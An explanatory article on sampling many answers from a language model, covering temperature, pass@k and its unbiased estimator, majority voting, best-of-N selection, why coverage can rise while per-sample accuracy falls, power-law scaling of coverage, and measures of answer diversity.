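# Answer diversity and accuracy when sampling many solutions from a language model

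## What is measured when a model answers a question many times?

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time and picks each piece partly by chance, so it may give different answers to the same question. Researchers and companies use this variation by having a model attempt a question ten, a hundred or even ten thousand times in parallel, then trying to get one good answer from the attempts. A *sample* is one complete attempt, made up of a *reasoning trace* (the steps the model writes out first) and a final answer. A sample can be long; in the software repair tests in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), each one was a whole session in which the model repeatedly used tools to search and edit the code.

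Sampling many answers to a question helps only if the answers differ. Settings that increase this variety can also make the average answer worse. A model may then produce at least one correct answer to more questions, even though a smaller share of its answers are correct. A correct answer among the samples must also be selected before it can be returned. Whether a change of settings counts as an improvement therefore depends on which measure is reported.

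### How a model draws its tokens

The pieces of text are *tokens*: words, parts of words, digits, punctuation marks. At each step the model takes in the question plus everything it has written so far, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The sampling program draws one token according to them, appends it to the text, and the next step begins. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, give the standard rule, which for a single token i comes to

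p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the *temperature*, a positive number that the user sets. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 |
| B | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 |
| C | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 |

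At T = 1 the model draws A about seven times as often as C, and at T = 0.5 about 55 times as often. Lowering the temperature gives the most likely token a larger share of the probability but never changes the order of the tokens. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the program always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called *greedy decoding*. In principle, every run then produces the same text, so Wu and colleagues generated one sample per question at temperature zero and 1,024 at each of the other temperatures they tried.

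A model that usually picks the most likely token will still rarely pick it at every step of a long answer. Suppose the most likely token has probability 0.9 at each of 100 steps. The chance that a run picks it every time is 0.9^100, or roughly one in 38,000. Two runs will therefore almost certainly differ at some point, after which each continues from its own text. The first difference may be a synonym that doesn't change the solution or the first word of a different method.

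Most setups also use *truncation*, which removes unlikely tokens before sampling. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) uses a default temperature of 0.6 and two truncation rules, one of which keeps only the 20 most likely tokens.

### Four ways to score the same ten answers

Suppose the right answer to an arithmetic problem is 56, and ten samples end in these final answers:

64, 56, 64, 48, 56, 64, 72, 56, 48, 64

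Three of the ten answers are right, so *per-sample accuracy* on this question is 30%. For a whole test, per-sample accuracy is the probability that a single sample is correct, averaged over the questions. Papers usually call it pass@1, and it is the accuracy to expect when asking each question once.

*Coverage*, or pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct. With k = 10, the question above counts as solved, and it would even if only one of the ten samples had ended in 56. A coverage figure means little without its k because, as Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples.

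Neither number involves *selection*, which means choosing one answer to return without knowing which is right. The simplest selection rule is the *majority vote*, which ignores the traces and returns the most frequent final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it for reasoning traces in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, so it is also called "self-consistency". The winning answer can have less than half the votes. In the example, 64 wins with four out of ten, although it is wrong. The rule also needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it does not apply directly to essays or proofs.

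The other common rule is *best-of-N*, which returns whichever of N samples a *verifier* rates highest. The verifier can be a set of tests that a computer program must pass, a proof checker, or a second model trained to grade solutions. With the same ten samples, best-of-ten gets the question right, where the vote got it wrong, if the verifier rates one of the samples ending in 56 highest. If it rates the lone 72 highest, best-of-ten returns a wrong answer that only one sample in ten reached, and does no better than the vote.

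With a perfect verifier, best-of-N and coverage would be the same. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe pass@k as the best of k samples when chosen by an oracle who already knows the tests. Coverage is therefore the upper limit for any rule that picks from the same samples. A real rule can fall well below that limit, as their results for Codex-S, an early OpenAI model for writing short programs, show. With one sample per problem, Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems. With 100 samples, it solved 44.5% when the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model itself was chosen, and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose.

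All four measures depend on how "correct" is defined. For code it usually means passing the tests. For mathematics it often means matching a final answer, so a lucky guess counts as much as a sound derivation. Lucky guesses have little effect on per-sample accuracy but matter a good deal for coverage at large k. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest many researchers use as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so ten thousand blind guesses would nearly always include the right one. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of samples per question from 1,024 to 13,312 on the 2025 contest, the model produced correct final answers to questions it had not solved before. They had GPT-5 check the traces against human-written solutions and found that these new correct answers were guesses.

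The answer key can also be wrong. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, one model could not reach 100% coverage on a set of grade-school problems, however many samples it drew, because one official answer was incorrect.

### Estimating coverage

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to draw five samples per question and count the questions with at least one success. This is noisy, because a question that the model gets right now and then will come out as solved or unsolved on the luck of five draws. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of samples per question, count the correct ones, c, and compute

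pass@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no right answer. If fewer than k samples are wrong, no such group exists and the question scores 1. With k = 1 the whole expression shrinks to c/n, which is ordinary per-sample accuracy. In their own experiments n was 200 and k went up to 100.

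Suppose a question has n = 20 samples, of which c = 4 are correct, and k = 5. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 ways to pick five of the twenty samples, and C(16, 5) = 4,368 ways to pick five of the sixteen wrong ones. The estimated probability that at least one of five samples is correct is 1 − 4,368/15,504 = 0.718.

If a model gets 4 out of 20 samples right, the chance that five samples drawn from those twenty without replacement are all wrong is 16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16 = 0.282, so the chance that at least one is right is 0.718. Setting p = 0.2 and treating the five samples as independent gives a 0.8^5 = 0.328 chance that all are wrong, and so a lower chance, 0.672, that at least one is right. This is equivalent to putting each sample back before the next draw, which means the same wrong sample can turn up twice. Without replacement, each wrong sample drawn leaves fewer wrong ones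 in the pool, so five failures in a row are less likely.

The figure to report is 0.718 because the estimator that produces it, the one with the binomial coefficients, is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all possible batches equals the true pass@5. The short route averages too low. The model's true chance of success on this question is unknown, and the count c varies from one batch of twenty to the next. If the true chance is 0.2, a batch will sometimes contain two correct answers and sometimes seven. Because the curve 1 − (1−p)^5 flattens as p grows, batches with too few successes lower the short-route figure by more than batches with too many raise it. The true pass@5 in this case is 0.672, but the short route averages 0.632, four points too low. The unbiased estimator averages exactly 0.672, because any k of the n samples are k independent attempts, so the average share of all-wrong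 groups must equal (1−p)^k. It can still be too high or too low on a single batch. If the true chance is 0.2, 0.718 is too high, and the short route happens to give the correct value for this batch.

The bias shrinks as n grows, so a model would seem better when a team draws more samples from it. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k.

The formula applies to each question separately, and the results are then averaged. For example, a test with one question that the model always gets right and one that it always gets wrong has a coverage of 50% at any k. Pooling the samples from both questions would give p = 0.5 and an incorrect coverage of 97% at k = 5.

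### From Codex to current practice

Codex, a model with further training on public code, made repeated sampling widely known in 2021. On 164 hand-written programming problems, it solved 28.8% with one sample each, and 70.2% of the problems had at least one working program among 100 samples. Chen and colleagues took the pass@k metric from earlier work on turning pseudocode into code. A year later, Wang and colleagues applied repeated sampling to questions with no tests to run. They drew 40 samples per question and chose the most common answer, which raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. In 2024, Brown and colleagues used up to 10,000 samples and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. With 250 attempts per issue, an open-weight model's coverage on a benchmark of real software faults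 rose from 15.9% to 56%, above the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%. On competition-style mathematics problems, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised a small Llama model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but accuracy with the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

By 2025, commercial systems were using the method. In *A Survey on Parallel Reasoning*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) list Grok 4, Claude 4 and Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as systems that use parallel techniques. They call best-of-N the dominant way to combine samples. They treat pass@k as a measure of potential because it relies on knowing the right answer, while a user gets only what the system returns. According to *BatchParScale* (2026), which proposes letting parallel attempts share information,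 the most common parallel method is still to draw independent samples and then combine them. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) names two obstacles to wider use: picking the correct solution from a large pool, and the delay while the model writes so many full solutions.

Some newer products run several agents in parallel without sampling independent answers. The "ultra" setting in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) coordinates four agents by default. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, it scores 91.9%, compared with 88.8% for the ordinary single-agent setup. The 91.9% is the success rate of the four agents working together. The pass@k formula does not apply to them because they are not making independent attempts at the same question.

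## How can many samples find more answers when each one is worse?

Changing the settings usually makes some questions easier for a model and others harder. If the model nearly always gets a question right, it can lose a few correct answers out of ten samples and still have at least one left. A small increase in its chance of success on a question it nearly always gets wrong can be enough to produce a correct answer among the ten. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct sample, can therefore rise while per-sample accuracy falls.

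### One question

Let p be the probability that one sample answers a given question correctly. A sample is wrong with probability 1 − p. If the samples are independent, so that the outcome of one tells nothing about the others, all k of them are wrong with probability (1−p)^k. The chance that at least one is right is

coverage = 1 − (1−p)^k

If each sample is independently correct with probability p = 0.2, the chance that at least one of four samples is correct is 1 − 0.8^4 = 0.59. Raising that chance to 90% takes 11 samples at p = 0.2 and 230 at p = 0.01.

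Ordinary sampling draws each solution independently. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this on records of a small Llama model that had attempted 500 mathematics problems 256 times each, in five separate sessions. A problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce. They estimated the correlation between attempts at the same problem at 0.0007.

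The formula has no term for how the samples differ from one another. If p is 0.2, four samples have a 0.59 chance of including the right answer, whether the wrong samples all give the answer 64 or are scattered over fifty different numbers. The scattered set looks much more diverse, and it can help a majority vote because scattered errors are easier to outvote, but the scattering alone doesn't raise coverage. With the same number of samples, the only ways to raise coverage are to increase p, by moving probability from the wrong answers to the right one, or to make the samples depend on each other.

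For a single question, the temperature that is best for one sample is also best for a thousand, because the chance of at least one correct answer in k samples, 1 − (1−p)^k, rises with p for every k. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, credits this observation to Slocum and colleagues and uses it to correct the common explanation that larger budgets simply reward diversity. If the best temperature for a whole test changes with k, different questions must respond to temperature differently.

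They do, and the three-token vocabulary from the previous section shows why. Going from T = 0.5 to T = 1 makes token A, the favourite, less likely and tokens B and C more likely. If A is the right answer, p falls, and if B or C is right, p rises. Jeong gives the general rule for an idealised model that scores complete answers and draws one of them by softmax:

rate of change of ln p with T = (average score of all answers − average score of right answers) / T²

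Raising the temperature makes a right answer more likely when the average score of the right answers is below the average score of all answers, and less likely when it is above. Both averages weight each answer by its probability. In the example at T = 1, the average score of all answers is 1.575, so raising the temperature makes the right answer less likely if it is A (score 2) and more likely if it is B (score 1).

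### Averaging over a test

Coverage on a test is the average of the single-question formula over all the questions:

pass@k = average over questions of [1 − (1−p_i)^k]

where p_i is the success probability on question i. Pooling the samples from all the questions, which overstated coverage in the previous section, amounts to putting the average accuracy into the formula once. This shortcut gives too high a result whenever the questions differ in difficulty and k is at least 2.

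Calculating coverage from average accuracy can overestimate it because the curve 1 − (1−p)^k climbs steeply at small p and flattens as p grows. For any curve that bends this way, the average of the curve's values is at most its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). Take two questions with p = 0.9 and p = 0. Their average is 0.45, which gives an estimated coverage of 1 − 0.55^10 = 0.997 for ten samples. The true coverage is 0.50, since the first question is almost certainly solved and the second never is. The model will typically get nine right answers to the first question, but the eight extra ones don't help with the second.

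The error can be very large. Bay and Yearick used records published by Brown and colleagues to compute an average per-sample accuracy of 0.27 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. At that accuracy, the shortcut would predict 98% coverage after 13 samples, but measured coverage was 98% after 10,000.

Coverage therefore can't be estimated well from average accuracy alone. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) state in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that coverage is at least the per-sample accuracy and at most the shortcut value. With an accuracy of 0.45 and ten samples, coverage could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.997. The lower limit applies when the model always solves 45% of the questions and never solves the rest, so extra samples don't help. The upper limit applies when every question has the same p.

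### Two questions, two temperatures

Suppose a test has two questions. At a low temperature, the model answers the first correctly with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0. At a high temperature, these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. Per-sample accuracy is 0.45 at the low temperature and 0.40 at the high temperature.

| Samples (k) | Coverage, low temperature | Coverage, high temperature |
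|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.550 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.704 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.826 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.997 |

With two samples (k = 2), the high temperature overtakes the low one, scoring (0.91 + 0.19)/2 = 0.55 against (0.99 + 0)/2 = 0.495. More samples at the low temperature would add almost nothing, because the probability of solving the first question is already 0.99 and the second is never solved.

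At every k, the low temperature is better on the first question and the high temperature is better on the second, but the sizes of the two differences change with k. At k = 1, the chance of solving the first question is 0.2 lower at the high temperature, and the chance of solving the second is 0.1 higher. At k = 10, the chance is about 0.000006 lower on the first question and 0.65 higher on the second.

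The shortcut would not show the reversal. It depends only on average accuracy, so it would rank the low temperature first at every k. At k = 10, for example, it would give 0.997 for the low temperature and 0.994 for the high one.

Real models can show the same pattern. Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, raised the temperature from 0.6 to 2.5 on grade-school mathematics, and per-sample accuracy fell from 53% to 41% while coverage with ten samples rose from 63% to 81%. (Their model fills in a masked answer over many steps instead of writing from left to right.)

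The high temperature wins here only because it raises accuracy on the second question. If its accuracies had been 0.7 and 0, it would have lost at every k. Jeong notes that a setting at least as accurate as another on every question has at least as much coverage for any number of samples.

### What a point of accuracy is worth

How much coverage does a small gain in p buy? The slope of 1 − (1−p)^k with respect to p is

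k(1−p)^(k−1)

If each of k independent samples is correct with probability p, improving one sample matters only when the other k − 1 all fail, which happens with probability (1−p)^(k−1). Since there are k samples to improve, a small increase in p raises the chance of finding a correct answer by about k(1−p)^(k−1) times that increase.

At k = 10, the slope of coverage with respect to per-sample accuracy p is 10 × 0.3^9, or about 0.0002, at p = 0.7 and 10 × 0.95^9, or about 6.3, at p = 0.05. A small gain in accuracy therefore raises coverage about 32,000 times as much on the harder question. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.06 adds six percentage points of coverage, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.71 adds less than a thousandth of a point. The slope is 1 at about p = 0.23, so a small gain in accuracy raises coverage by more than the gain itself only when p is below that value.

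*RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training models on pass@k directly, explains why coverage rises more slowly as per-sample accuracy increases. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so if the model already finds a right answer within k attempts, giving that answer more probability leaves less for alternatives where it might help more. The slope is never negative, however, so raising per-sample accuracy on any single question can't lower coverage on that question. Barakat and colleagues conclude that the two measures can conflict only after averaging over questions.

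The slope is steepest at p = 0, where it equals k, but that doesn't mean the most hopeless questions decide the result. A change of temperature is unlikely to add a whole percentage point to a question with p = 0.0001. Suppose instead that it raises p by a tenth of its current value. The gain in coverage is then about a tenth of

kp(1−p)^(k−1)

which is the probability that exactly one of the k samples is right. With ten samples it is 0.0001 at p = 0.7, 0.39 at p = 0.1 and 0.01 at p = 0.001. It peaks at p = 1/k. Proportional changes in accuracy therefore matter most on questions where success tends to hang on a single sample.

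Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, reach a similar result by considering how much one more sample helps. They define a question's hardness as the number of samples that gives a 63% chance of solving it, and show that an extra sample raises that chance most when the hardness equals the number of samples already drawn. The gain stays above about 37% of its peak over roughly a twentyfold range of hardness. For ten samples, that range corresponds to a single-sample success rate p between about 0.016 and 0.27. Two settings may have very different values of p on questions outside this range and still have nearly the same coverage, because both almost always solve the easier questions and almost never solve the harder ones.

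### When the best temperature rises with k, and when it falls

This explains why the best temperature is often higher with more samples, because as k grows, coverage depends more on harder questions, and a higher temperature tends to help with those. That tendency is an assumption about models, which Jeong makes precise. Suppose that at every temperature, a further increase is proportionally more helpful (or less harmful) on questions with lower p. Suppose also that coverage, plotted against temperature, has a single peak for each k. Then the best temperature never falls as k grows.

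Jeong illustrates this with two equally sized groups of questions and a dial. Turning the dial from 0 to 1 lowers p from 0.60 to 0.30 on the easy group and raises it from 0.25 to 0.40 on the hard group. The best setting is 0 for one or two samples, 0.32 for three and 0.67 for ten. As k grows further, the best setting approaches 0.78, where p is the same for both groups.

In a second example, the best dial position falls as the number of samples grows. The easy group is now only a fifth of the questions. Turning the dial up lowers p on these questions from 0.7 to 0.1 and raises p on the rest from 0.2 to 0.8. With one sample, the best position is 1, since it favours the larger group. But the formerly easy questions are the hard ones at that position, so with more samples it becomes worthwhile to turn the dial back down. The best position is 0.72 for three samples and approaches 0.42 with many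 more. The pass@k formula therefore doesn't guarantee that the best temperature rises with the number of samples.

### Why coverage climbs so slowly

On real tests, coverage often keeps growing over thousands of samples. Brown and colleagues looked for a formula for this growth and borrowed one from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which had related success on coding problems to the computation spent on training. Adapted to repeated sampling, it is

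−ln(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants for a given model and test. When coverage is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the miss rate, 1 − pass@k. The formula then says that the miss rate falls as a power of k. Brown and colleagues found the fit less exact than the scaling laws for training, and poorest on a set of formal proofs.

If each sample has probability p of answering a question correctly, the chance that all k samples miss is (1−p)^k. This miss rate shrinks by the same factor with every extra sample, so it falls exponentially, which is much faster than any power law. Yet the average over many questions can fall as a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows both patterns in data from Pythia, a family of open models, attempting 128 competition problems. The miss rate fell exponentially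 on each problem, but the average across problems fell as a power law.

The explanation lies in how much questions vary in difficulty. Let p be the chance that one sample solves a given question. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the average chance that all k samples miss is the integral of (1−p)^k over that range, which is exactly 1/(k+1). This miss rate is 10% after 9 samples, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If every question had p = 0.5 instead, it would already be 0.2% after 9 samples.

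The difference arises because the first few samples solve the easy questions, and those left are harder than the original test. In the evenly spread case, the questions still unsolved after 99 samples have an average p of about 1%. Roughly, k samples solve the questions with p well above 1/k and miss those with p well below it, so the miss rate is close to the share of questions with p under 1/k. How fast coverage grows therefore depends on how many questions have p close to zero.

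Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of questions near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), then −ln(pass@k) falls as k^(−b) for large k. They also prove that, under mild conditions, −ln(pass@k) follows this power law only if the density has that shape.

The Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, gives an exact case. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1−p)^(β−1), where α controls the shape near 0 and β the shape near 1. Bay and Yearick give the miss rate as

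Γ(α+β)Γ(β+k) / [Γ(β)Γ(α+β+k)] ≈ [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · k^(−α) for large k

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. Setting α = β = 1 gives the evenly spread case and its 1/(k+1). The exponent is α alone, and β affects only the constant in front.

Halving the miss rate therefore takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples. That is 2 times as many for α = 1, 4 times for α = 0.5, and 16 times for α = 0.25, where many more questions have p near zero. If every question had p = 0.5, one extra sample would halve the miss rate.

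*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that, at large k, distinguishing a question with a per-sample success rate of p = 0.25 from one with p = 0.75 gives almost no information about coverage. It therefore proposes spending additional samples on the hardest questions when forecasting coverage. Likewise, with thousands of samples, a change in temperature improves coverage mainly by raising p on questions where it was near zero, and even a large drop in p on questions the model usually solves has little effect.

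Success doesn't always grow as a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied repeated attempts to make models comply with harmful requests. Against Llama 3 8B Instruct, every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of near-impossible cases to slow the average, and the success rate grew faster than a power law. If some questions have p exactly 0, however, coverage levels off below 100%. In the data from Brown and colleagues, 87 of 140 programming-contest problems had no correct solution among 10,000 samples, but we can't tell from those samples whether p is zero on these problems or just tiny.

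Forecasts beyond the number of samples drawn have a related weakness. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n samples per question do not in general determine coverage for k greater than n, even with an unlimited supply of questions. They construct a distribution of difficulty that produces exactly the same counts of successes in 64 samples as the evenly spread one, but its miss rate eventually falls exponentially, while the evenly spread one's follows 1/(k+1) for every k. They also used 16 samples per question from four sets of Brown and colleagues' results to bound the miss rate at k = 1,000. The highest value consistent with the counts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and test. A fitted power law can still forecast well, but it assumes a shape for the distribution near a success rate of zero,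 which can't be determined from the samples.

### Samples that avoid succeeding together

Everything so far assumes independent samples. Dropping that assumption allows coverage to rise with no change in p at all.

In the earlier example, with p = 0.2 and k = 4, each sample is like a spin of a wheel with one-fifth of its rim marked "correct". Four independent samples are four separate spins, and at least one lands on the marked part with probability 0.59. Suppose instead that the wheel is spun once and read at four pointers, a quarter-turn apart. Each pointer still has a 0.2 chance of showing "correct", but the marked part is shorter than a quarter-turn, so two pointers can never show it at once. The four chances therefore add up, and coverage is 0.80.

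The expected number of correct samples is 0.8 with either independent samples or the four pointers. With independent samples, there's an 18% chance that two or more are right, and the extra correct ones don't add to coverage. The four pointers spread the same expected number of correct samples over more runs. At the opposite extreme, four copies of a single sample would all be right or all be wrong, so coverage would be only 0.20.

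If each sample is right with probability p, the coverage of k samples cannot exceed kp or 1, whichever is smaller. *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) derives this limit from the rule that the chance of at least one event is at most the sum of the events' separate chances. Coverage reaches kp only when no two samples are ever right together. The paper's method uses shared random numbers much like the evenly spaced pointers. In tests of small models on short puzzles, it matched the coverage of independent sampling with 25–47% fewer samples.

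The chance of finding a right answer still depends only on the pattern of successes. Making the wrong samples differ from one another doesn't raise that chance if the right ones occur together as often as before. A set arranged so that only one sample can be right also works poorly with a majority vote, because any wrong answer that appears twice will beat the right one.

The possible gain from dependence between samples is also limited. It is small on easy questions, where independent samples already succeed, and on very hard ones, where successes rarely coincide anyway. With ten samples that are each correct with probability p, the highest possible chance of at least one correct answer is 1.00 at p = 0.5, against 0.999 for independent samples, and 0.10 at p = 0.01, against 0.096. For k samples, the gap is widest at p = 1/k, where independent samples all fail with probability (1−1/k)^k but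 at least one ideally arranged sample always succeeds. Helcig and Jaggi prove that dependence can add no more than this on any question if each sample's accuracy stays fixed. This maximum gain is 0.35 for ten samples and below 0.37 for any number, so a larger gain requires a higher p.

In the two-question example, the second question has p = 0.1 at the high temperature, the value at which ten samples gain most from perfect spacing. Perfect spacing would raise its coverage from 0.65 to 1, and coverage on the whole test from 0.83 to 1.00, while per-sample accuracy stayed at 0.40. At the low temperature the second question has p = 0, so no arrangement of the samples can solve it.

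## How is diversity across samples measured?

Ten solutions to the same problem can differ in their wording, equations, final answers or methods. Researchers measure all of these and tend to call each result "diversity", but the measures can disagree. For example, samples may become more varied in wording while using fewer methods. An increase in any one measure also doesn't necessarily increase coverage. A diversity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the measure compares and whether it includes wrong samples.

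### Next-token entropy

The cheapest measure uses the probabilities that the model computes before each token is drawn. The entropy of the next token is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the probability of token i and the sum runs over the vocabulary. H is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For the three-token vocabulary used earlier, H is 0.44 at T = 0.5 and 0.83 at T = 1, and it can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, average H over every position in the generated text and over the test questions.

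A high H means the model could easily have written a different token, but that token may only be a synonym. The choice between two methods may come at one step in a thousand, so it barely affects the average. Equal entropy doesn't guarantee equal coverage. Rath and colleagues cite an experiment in which Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of models trained by reinforcement learning until their entropy matched that of the original models. This narrowed the gap in pass@k but did not close it.

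### Final answers

The same formula works for final answers, with the share of samples that give each answer in place of the token probabilities. The ten answers from the first section were 64 (four times), 56 (three times), 48 (twice) and 72 (once). Their entropy is 1.28, and e^1.28 is 3.60, which means they are as varied as 3.60 equally common answers would be. A simpler version of this *effective number* of answers uses squared shares:

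effective number = 1 / Σ s_j²

where s_j is the share of samples giving answer j. Here the sum is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the effective number is 3.33. Squaring gives rare answers less weight, which is why 3.33 is lower than 3.60.

The sum of squares, 0.30, is the chance that two random draws from the ten samples give the same answer, if the same sample can be drawn twice. Of the 45 pairs of different samples, 10 (22%) match. Because the formula includes cases where a sample matches itself, it makes small batches look less diverse than the model is, so a fair comparison needs batches of the same size.

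A majority vote uses only these shares, so answer diversity is most relevant to voting. But the effective number doesn't depend on which answer is correct, and would be 3.33 whether the right answer was 64 or 72. It also tends to fall as accuracy rises on questions with a single right answer. A model that is always right on such questions has an effective number of 1, even if every trace uses a different method.

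*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) examined votes among different models and found that one measure, "strict diversity", mostly reflects how often the models are wrong. Strict diversity is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. Two identical copies of a model with 60% accuracy would therefore score 0.40 although they never differ, and two copies of a model with 30% accuracy would score 0.70. Across all groups of three chosen from 30 models, the rank correlation between strict diversity and the average error rate was 0.99.

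### Wording

*Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of texts, divided by the total number of n-grams. For example, "add three to five" and "add five to three" contain eight words in total but only four different ones, so distinct-1 is 0.5. All six pairs of consecutive words are different, so distinct-2 is 1, the highest possible value, even though both phrases describe the same addition.

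Self-BLEU measures how much samples overlap, so a higher score means less diversity. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's n-grams also appear in a set of reference texts. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) describes self-BLEU as the average of the BLEU scores obtained by scoring each sample with all the others as references. The diversity figure is one minus that average.

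Sample length affects these measures. Distinct-n tends to fall as samples get longer, because longer texts have more chances to repeat an n-gram. Cutting every sample to the same number of words gives a fairer comparison.

### Embeddings and the Vendi Score

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Diversity is usually measured as the average cosine distance over all pairs of samples, where the cosine distance between two lists a and b is 1 − a·b/(|a||b|).

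An average over pairs becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. Suppose the samples fall into m equally common groups that have nothing in common with each other. If each sample is also paired with itself, the average dissimilarity is 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that gives 2, 4 and 8 instead. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all n samples, where each sample has similarity 1 with itself:

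Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of K/n. They are never negative and sum to one, so they can replace the answer shares in the entropy formula. For two samples with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1+s)/2 and (1−s)/2, which gives a Vendi Score of 2 for s = 0, 1.75 for s = 0.5, 1.22 for s = 0.9 and 1 for identical samples.

If two samples have similarity 1 when their final answers match and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues are the answer shares, and the ten answers above score 3.60. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of measures. The order-2 measure corresponds to the squared-share figure, 3.33.

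Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics in a set, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, and how different the topics were. The average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, ranked the sets less accurately than several alternatives. Graph Entropy, which is computed on a network that links the texts, did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order. The Vendi Score reached 0.77. Some results changed with the embedding model. This ranking of measures also may not hold for samples that answer one mathematics question, because those samples share a topic and can run to several pages, while the test used single sentences on different topics.

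### Equations and program structure

For mathematics, *Progress or Regress?* (2024) introduced *distinct equations*, the number of different equations in a set of solutions divided by the total number of equations. Suppose two solutions differ only in whether they subtract or divide first. One contains 2x + 3 = 11, 2x = 8 and x = 4, and the other contains 2x + 3 = 11, x + 1.5 = 5.5 and x = 4. Four of the six equations are different, so the score is 0.67, while two identical solutions would score 0.50.

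One way to measure diversity among programs is to compare their syntax trees, which represent each loop, condition and expression as a node with its parts branching off below it. The edit distance between two trees is the smallest number of nodes that must be inserted, deleted or relabeled to turn one into the other. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) averages this distance over all pairs of passing programs for a problem and scales it by the size of the largest tree.

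On a set of short programming problems, the base model had a tree distance of 0.072, compared with 0.264 for a version trained on deliberately varied programs. Raising the base model's temperature to 2.6 brought its coverage with 100 samples to 91%, not clearly distinguishable from the trained model's 96%, but raised its tree distance to only 0.175. Models with similar coverage can therefore differ considerably in structural variety.

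Programs with different syntax trees can still use the same algorithm, since the same calculation can be written as a loop or as a single expression. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, also ran programs on the same inputs and counted two as different if any of their outputs differed. This method suits open-ended tasks. If a task has only one right output for each input, all correct programs produce the same outputs, so the method can't detect any diversity among them.

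### Solution approaches

*Approach-level diversity* is variation in the methods that correct solutions use, rather than in their wording. One contest problem is to count the towers of eight cubes that can be built from two red, three blue and four green cubes, with one cube left over. One approach is to add the leftover cube to the top of each tower. Each tower then matches exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, and there are 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260 of those. Another approach is to count the towers separately for each colour of leftover cube, which gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260.

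*Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted published human solutions to 80 contest problems into 217 approaches. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 95–100% of the problems correctly when asked for one solution. When asked for several different solutions in one reply, they each produced between 110 and 184 valid approaches. Models with nearly perfect accuracy can therefore differ widely in how many approaches they produce. These figures don't show how varied ordinary sampling would be, because the human solutions came from many people and the solutions in one reply aren't independent samples.

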